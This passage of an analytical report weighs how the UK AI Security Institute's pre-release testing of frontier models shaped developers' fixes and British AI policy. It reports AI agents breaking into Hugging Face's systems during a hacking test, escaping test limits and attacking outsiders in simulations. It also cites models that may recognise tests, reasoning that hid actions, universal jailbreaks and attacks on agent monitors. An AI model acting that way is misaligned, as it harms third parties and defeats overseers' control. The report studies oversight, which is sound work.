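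These accounts deserve more weight than praise would, because the companies were admitting weaknesses in their own products. The accounts are general, which is reasonable because a detailed description could help someone attack a system with a similar flaw. But neither company published before-and-after measurements of the repairs, so readers cannot tell how much harder the systems became to attack. By that December, AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

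AISI also shares the credit with its American counterpart. Anthropic's account covered both institutes' work without separating their contributions. OpenAI's most striking example was two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it fixed within one business day, but the American institute found them, so they are not evidence of AISI's influence.

In its December 2025 press release, the UK government said that AISI was "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before their systems came into wide use. The companies' accounts support this for OpenAI and Anthropic but are not evidence about other developers.

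### What system cards attribute to AISI

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that one jailbreak found by AISI got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching the flaw when it released the model, but argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

According to the GPT-5.6 system card from July 2026, OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported and released the model even though AISI expected to find more. Anthropic likewise released Claude Fable 5 to the public after AISI developed a partial jailbreak in a few days of testing.

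None of these findings visibly changed a model's risk level. A jailbreak reveals a weakness in a model's protections, but OpenAI's risk levels for hacking depend on what the model can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below the top rating of "Critical". A jailbreak would not have raised that rating, but it could have delayed the release if OpenAI had judged the protections inadequate for a model at that level.

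AISI's work may also have a longer-lasting effect that developers do not credit to it in any card. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had checked the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, but it did not say who had found them. If those jailbreaks include the attacks AISI found on GPT-5.6, AISI helped make Astra more robust.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI assigns risk levels under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules first published in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

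AISI says its Zero Energy result, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated network, supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra that rating three months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical |
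| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the model's system card and releases it |
| Mid-November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results for both models |

AISI could have contributed privately before September. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August announcement, said the company would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. But when OpenAI explained the rating on 1 September, it relied on its own benchmarks and on expert-led assessments, and did not mention AISI.

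OpenAI could have justified the rating on that evidence alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public set of known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

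The order is less certain for GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI tested it in November and OpenAI had rated it Critical by the time AISI published. However, OpenAI already had a strong reason to rate it Critical, because it succeeded a model with that rating.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September concerned finding and exploiting flaws in particular pieces of software. AISI's Zero Energy result adds evidence closer to the other route to a Critical rating, because the models received a broad goal and had to work out an attack on a whole network. The support is incomplete because a configuration mistake let the models skip part of the network's defences and nobody responded to the attack.

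Irregular, another outside tester, was more cautious about hardened targets. It judged that Astra could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but wrote that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra was also no better than Sol at evasion in Irregular's isolated challenges, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. These findings do not contradict OpenAI's rating outright, because the companies tested different systems and "hardened" has no agreed measure. Whether Astra meets the threshold therefore depends partly on how strictly one interprets that word.

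Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, encrypted saved versions of the model, and delayed parts of its development and release. At launch, it planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. AISI's Zero Energy report came out afterwards, so it cannot have caused any of these decisions.

OpenAI gave another reason for some of the changes. During a hacking test earlier that summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. This accident is at least as plausible a cause of the new controls as anything outside testers told OpenAI.

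### The vulnerability count

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has "identified dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing frontier models before release. Their source is the 2025–26 annual report of AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They use the figure to describe AISI's three years of work, but the report covers only the year to March 2026.

The count covers weaknesses AISI found. It does not show how many the companies fixed, how serious they were, or how many the companies already knew about. "Dozens" is plausible because OpenAI alone had acknowledged more than a dozen reports by September 2025.

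Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported a far larger figure of 62,000 vulnerabilities, from an exercise with Gray Swan AI in which people attacked AI agents. A total that high almost certainly counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same weakness in slightly different ways. It is therefore not comparable to the annual report's figure, and is even weaker evidence about repairs.

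The department's headline indicators do not appear to measure whether companies repair the weaknesses AISI finds. DSIT (2026) lists AISI's work under the goal of "technology you can trust", and the only key indicator for that goal is the share of adults who have recently come across potentially harmful content online. That share could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AISI. The report lists the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement of AISI's year, and the department plans to invest £240 million in the institute over four years. A yearly count of serious weaknesses that companies had confirmed and repaired would better show what this money achieves.

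### Findings with no visible response

Some findings led to no publicly known change in the model tested. When Anthropic announced the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it mentioned the joint British and American tests but kept the model at its existing safety level based on its own evaluation. This may have been the right decision, since the results were not alarming, and such results can still be useful to a company.

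Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 after UK AISI and CAISI had reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of their attacks. Because the weights are public, Moonshot can no longer repair the copies that people have downloaded.

AISI's finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks conflicts with how OpenAI described the model at launch. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because of tests with forbidden decoy targets, based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol in AISI's simulations.

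Both results can be correct, but OpenAI's card reports only the reassuring one. The card's change log has six entries up to 29 September, and none mentions AISI's finding. On 9 September OpenAI did add a warning that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is sound and fits AISI's finding, but OpenAI added it nearly three weeks before AISI published. The log covers only one day after AISI published, which was very little time for a formal response, and OpenAI may have made changes without announcing them.

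Anthropic responded more openly to AISI's July incident by publishing its own assessment of what Claude Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often in AISI's simulations, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem, because the models may only have become better at recognising tests.

The public has seen hardly any findings about several large developers' models, so it has little basis for judging how those developers responded. Titles on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 announce a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards, but none announces test results for a named model from either company. The agreements show that the companies are willing to cooperate, and AISI may have found and reported weaknesses under them, but they don't show that either company fixed any.

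### The October 2026 paper on best practice

In October the AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from reporting problems with particular models to recommending how companies should develop them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks. It warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model, so a test shortly before release would come too late to catch them.

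The paper sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent, drawing on its three years of testing. AISI hopes to develop these practices with companies until they can inform formal technical standards, but it stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI's access depends on companies' goodwill, and a voluntary approach makes it easier for them to cooperate. It also leaves them free to ignore any recommendation that would slow them down.

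On the day the paper appeared, Daws (2026) described it in a press article, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, as guidance on gaps in how companies train and test their models. Eleven days later, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. No developer appears to have publicly cited the paper yet as the reason for changing a practice, though it came out less than two months ago.

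Even if companies do what the paper recommends, it will be difficult to tell whether the paper was the reason. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on models in development in August and September, including isolated test environments and monitoring of Astra during training. AISI says it developed its views in partnership with industry, so some of its recommendations may describe what the most careful companies already do. The paper would then matter most to developers that have not yet adopted those practices.

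### Why influence is hard to establish

Companies test their own models and hire other testers, so more than one tester may find the same weakness. Suppose AISI reports 12 weaknesses to a company whose staff have already found nine of them. The company can truthfully announce that it has fixed 12 weaknesses reported by AISI, although only three were new to it. The other nine reports might still have helped, for example by persuading managers to make a repair sooner. Outsiders would need to know how much the two lists overlapped to judge AISI's contribution, and companies do not publish this.

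OpenAI attributes part of the improvement in GPT-5.6's safeguards to universal jailbreaks that it found through intensive automated testing. AISI was also finding universal jailbreaks in the same model. Both sets of findings could have contributed to the same fix, and the published record does not show how much each contributed.

On 23 July 2026 AISI published lessons from attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their agents. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The timing alone doesn't show that AISI influenced OpenAI, which had also just dealt with the Hugging Face incident and discovered how capable Astra was.

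Both the companies and the government have an interest in how AISI's influence is reported. A developer gains credibility by saying that a government body helped it improve its safeguards, and ministers want to show that AISI is worth its budget. But a company may keep quiet about a major fix to avoid admitting how bad the weakness was. AISI's private influence could therefore be larger or smaller than the public accounts suggest.

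In ordinary software security, researchers report a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and a public notice then identifies the flaw and often credits the person who found it. These notices let readers trace some of the researchers' influence. In September 2025 AISI and the NCSC examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. OpenAI has since said it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. AISI's influence would be much easier to trace if a public notice gave each jailbreak's rating, who found it and when the company blocked it.

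Deciding when a jailbreak has been fixed would be harder than deciding when a software flaw has. A software company can often correct the faulty code and confirm that the attack no longer works, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave the model open to a slightly different version, as AISI expected after OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6. A useful notice would therefore also need to report whether the original testers had tried again and how long they took to jailbreak the model again.

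## How ministers, Parliament and officials used the findings

Unlike AISI, ministers and Parliament can turn a recommendation into a legal duty. They have often cited the institute, but usually to show that the government is acting rather than to report a particular result. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a typical example. In a written answer on national security on 5 March, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the institute's work with companies and security officials but did not mention any tests.

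| Date | Speaker | What the speaker cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | The government, in a press release | Results of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* | To reassure, and to defend working with developers |
| 8 January 2026 | A member of the House of Lords | AISI's size and role | To criticise the delay in making binding rules |
| 5 March 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | AISI's role | To answer a question on national security |
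| 28 April 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | AISI's role | To defend regulating AI where people use it |
| 16 June 2026 | A member of the House of Lords | Jailbreaks of Anthropic's models | To argue for a power to block releases |
| 16 June 2026 | The minister replying | AISI's access before release | To defend the current approach |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham, prime minister | A letter from AISI's directors | To warn, and to argue for an international agreement |

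In the January debate, the speaker gave AISI misleading praise, saying that it "provides the safety check on new technology" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AISI has said since May 2024 that its tests give no assurance that a model is safe. The same speaker complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled.

### The Seoul summit

AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, the day before Britain and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit. At the summit, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

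AISI found that basic attacks worked on all four models it tried, which would have been a good argument for firmer terms. But companies and governments must have settled most of the wording before AISI published the results, so publication probably had little effect on the terms. The companies had received their own results privately, and nobody has shown whether those changed what they were willing to sign.

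### The December 2025 press release

The UK government issued its press release on the same day as the *Trends Report*. In it, the government first says that safeguards are improving. It then admits, in a subordinate clause, that every system tested "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", and ends the sentence with "huge strides are being made".

| Wording of the release | What AISI had found |
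|---|---|
| Every system is vulnerable to "some form of bypass" | Universal jailbreaks for every system tested, which drew out information nearly as accurate as an unprotected model would give |
| A "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations" | An attack time of 10 minutes for one model and just over seven hours for another, on biological misuse only |
| Models help non-experts do laboratory work "previously" out of their reach | Novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but AISI gave no results for a control group |
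| An expert-level hacking task needs "up to 10 years of experience" | Three to ten years is AISI's practitioner level, one below expert |
| The length of some hacking tasks doubles roughly every eight months | Eight months was an upper bound, so the true pace could have been faster |

The release did disclose the weakness, and AISI itself had used the improvement as a headline. The main problem is that readers would learn little about how large the weakness or the improvement was. "Some form of bypass" could describe a trick that produces one mildly improper answer, but AISI had found something much worse in every system.

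The arithmetic behind the 40-fold figure is right, since seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes. But "between model generations" suggests that the whole field moved from minutes to hours, and AISI had compared only two models. It would have been fairer to say that AISI's experts could still break every system, but that for one kind of misuse, a newer model took them hours to break and an earlier one took minutes.

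The release also defines safeguards as protections that make sure "AI behaves as intended", but AISI had measured how well they stop people from misusing a model. Someone who read only the release could conclude that models had become less likely to act against their developers' wishes, which the time needed for an attack does not measure.

Not all of the other errors understate the risk. The line about laboratory work makes models sound more dangerous than the published evidence could show, while the two lines on hacking understate what AISI had found. Careless summarising explains this mix better than a consistent attempt to play down risk, although the section on safeguards does lean towards good news.

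Some press coverage was balanced. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* included both the improvement and the vulnerability in its headline. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* included only the improvement in its headline and didn't mention the vulnerability until the third paragraph.

According to the release, the *Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations, but the government defended existing policy in a factsheet published the same day. It wrote that regulators should respond to how people use AI in each setting, and contrasted this with "rigid, one‑size‑fits‑all rules". AISI's results don't favour either approach, because its tests measured what models could do and how well their safeguards held, and did not compare ways of regulating them.

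### Claude Mythos Preview and the June debate

AISI published its hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026. Fifteen days later, Narayan answered a written question about whether developers should need independent safety assessments before developing AI with dangerous offensive abilities. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that, for the "vast majority" of systems, regulation should apply where people use the AI, and described AISI's role as building evidence on the risks.

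This was a weak answer to that question because a rule for the vast majority of systems doesn't settle what to do about the few that can carry out a long attack on a company network. Regulation at the point of use works on hospitals, banks and employers, which have a regulator and a reason to obey it, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a network has no regulator and no reason to obey one.

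The argument intensified in June, after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the Lords exchange of 16 June, in which one member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off anyone who was not a US citizen. The minister confirmed that both models were now unavailable worldwide. Another member pointed out that the US government had acted under existing legislation.

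A third member used AISI's findings to argue for a similar power in Britain. The member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, including weaknesses that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law letting AISI delay or prevent a launch.

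The speaker was right that AISI developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 and that Anthropic released the model. But the partial jailbreak in AISI's published interim results was for hacking, and those results do not mention dangerous substances. The speaker may have known of other findings or confused Fable 5 with the earlier systems that AISI had jailbroken for biological misuse.

The minister did not say whether AISI should have the power, and did not argue that a partial jailbreak was too little to justify blocking a release. The minister said that AISI had tested both models before launch, that the government had given advice to companies and regulators, and that existing regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own sectors.

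The minister also told the House that AISI "publishes its findings so that others can see them". AISI publishes only some of its findings, and the member who wanted a new power could not have used the unpublished ones to argue for it.

In another Lords debate, on 4 June, a speaker praised AISI's work as world leading but also wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker warned against a repeat of the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass.

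### The committees

The strongest parliamentary call for a law came on 14 September 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, but its case relied little on AISI's tests. The committee, drawn from both Houses, had taken more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten hearings.

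The harms in the report's summary include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, automated flags for disciplining workers, and facial recognition in public without consent. AISI's main published tests cover none of these. The committee gave AISI a section of about two pages and credited the government with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. For all other risks, it criticised a patchwork of laws with no single body in charge, and said developers could pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Citing this report as proof that AISI's findings led Parliament to demand a bill therefore overstates their role.

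Two Commons committees dealt more directly with AISI's subject. On 4 September, the science committee wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, had wanted to question AISI since July. On 7 September, Byrne complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when members were away (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on the last panel of a hearing that also took evidence from four developers and from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

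The business committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British regulation:

1. No definition of the harms and acceptable risks
2. No statutory powers of access to models
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, internal use and containment
5. No required safety evidence before release
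6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to stop
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. Unclear liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

Several of these match problems in AISI's record. The institute depends on companies' consent for early access, cannot require a repair, and could do nothing about copies of Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights. The committee's summary also mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments. AISI's July incident is a poor example of that, because its agents already had open internet access.

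### The letter of 29 November

AISI intervened most directly in policy when its two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) mixed test results with judgements about the future, and the judgements attracted most of the attention.

| Statement | Kind of statement | Support in AISI's published work |
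|---|---|---|
| The length of hacking task that models can finish was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five | Test result | Direct, from its estimates of November 2025 and February 2026 |
| The strongest models since February have improved faster still | Test result, partly interpreted | Two models beat the trend in spring, but AISI could not then tell whether a faster trend had begun |
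| Companies use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development | Observation about companies | Little, since AISI's main published tests do not measure it |
| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | Judgement | Strong, including jailbreaks of every system tested and models whose reasoning hid their actions |
| No reliable evidence shows that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | Judgement about missing evidence | Reasonable, because AISI can test only the models that exist |
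| AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it | Forecast | Indirect, and the directors called themselves "highly uncertain" |

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the figures on hacking tasks. The two estimates cover different periods, so reading them side by side gives the misleading impression that progress suddenly accelerated over the winter.

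The letter's forecast goes well beyond AISI's tests. Models' improved hacking ability and the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 in July are both reasons to expect that models will be harder to control. But neither shows how quickly methods of control will improve, and the forecast depends on whether those methods improve faster than the models do. The directors were open about this. Governments have to act partly on such judgements because they cannot wait until future systems are built and tested, but the judgements deserve less confidence than a measured success rate.

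### Burnham's evidence on human control

On 30 November, Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read out two passages, neither of which contained a test result, and kept the directors' hedges in both.

In its letter, AISI called it highly uncertain whether AI systems could develop better ones without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Burnham then gave the MPs his own judgement, that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed those words to AISI's letter, but the transcript shows they were Burnham's. The story therefore credited AISI with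 a stronger claim than the letter made in that passage.

In the official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham similarly describes the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The announcement uses more careful words such as "could" elsewhere, but leaves out the directors' statement that they were highly uncertain.

Burnham's other evidence came from the NCSC. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI appeared to have helped in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The count is worrying, but it depends on victims recognising that an attacker used AI and reporting it, and public attention could also raise it. AISI's best evidence on hacking, the Zero Energy result, came out a day after Burnham spoke. AISI had done some of that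 testing in mid-November, so its directors probably already knew the outcome when they wrote.

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People must control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to step in.
- Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
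- Developers should build AI for the public good and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The third would extend what AISI already does with companies' consent. Byrne told Burnham that consent might not be enough, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The fourth is hard to reconcile with releasing the weights of powerful models, which makes them available to everyone. AISI had found in July that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, but Burnham did not propose a rule on open-weight models.

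He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait until then to act, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### Advice to organisations

Officials have used the findings more immediately than legislators have. By June 2026 the NCSC and AISI had published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. That month, the minister told the Lords that the government had also advised companies and regulators after the Mythos tests, because many basic precautions would make such models less effective.

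That claim was consistent with AISI's April finding, which covered only weakly defended networks. By December it needed qualifying, when the Zero Energy result showed that two newer models could get past much stronger defences if nobody responded to the attack.

The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy is the clearest case of officials acting on a single named result. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the advice, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give part of it legal force. The bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, cover data centres and IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

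The Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office, which announced the funding, did not say how much of it would go to AISI. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and the government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is at least as likely to have prompted the review as AISI's findings.

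### Use by other governments

Other countries have mostly used AISI as a partner. AISI announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. These agreements show that governments value its expertise, but they are not evidence that its findings changed policy in either country. The American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would be a far more important case if AISI's jailbreak had prompted them. A member of the Lords said that flaws in the model led to the restrictions but did not say who found those flaws, and the minister declined to discuss American decisions.

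When Peter Kyle was technology secretary, he cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a letter about AISI. He used it to argue that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious users. His letter shows a British minister using an international report to justify AISI's work, which is different from foreign governments relying on AISI's results. AISI also provided the secretariat for the 2025 edition, so any use of its findings there would be weaker evidence of outside endorsement than it looks.

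Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments adopt them, the standards will influence other countries more directly than any of AISI's test results has visibly done so far.

### Voluntary testing or binding rules

Supporters of the current approach can point to a good record of access. AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, when few other organisations could. Companies gave it versions of their models with the safeguards off, admitted that it had found serious flaws, and kept cooperating after it published embarrassing results. A legal power might make companies more guarded and leave lawyers to decide what AISI saw.

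Supporters of binding rules can accept all of that and still object that a company may release a model despite AISI's findings, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. No British official can require the company to wait. AISI's access is also less secure than it looks. It lost access for 17 days in September when the White House intervened.

The record is good evidence that voluntary testing can find dangers and much weaker evidence that it can contain them. But none of the cases cited in Parliament involved a company going ahead with a release against AISI's advice. AISI leaves release decisions to developers, so nobody has tested whether they would follow such advice. The Fable 5 jailbreak was partial, and Anthropic may have been right to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The case for a power to stop releases therefore depends more on how bad a future finding might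 be than on past harm.

The case for a legal right of access is stronger, because the interruption in September did happen. But most of the leading companies are American, and a British law might not help much if the US government forbade them to comply. A power to block a launch in Britain would not stop attackers abroad from using the model, nor could it recall open weights.

### Legislation by early December 2026

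No AI bill has followed. After the committee asked about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

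The government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators in its 20 November reply to the human rights committee, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British law. The government has set no timetable for such a law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a legislative response, and Parliament had still not passed it when Burnham spoke. It would let ministers add requirements later, but Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government planned in 2024 to put AISI on a statutory footing, but two years later the institute still has no legal right to see a model and no power to stop its release.
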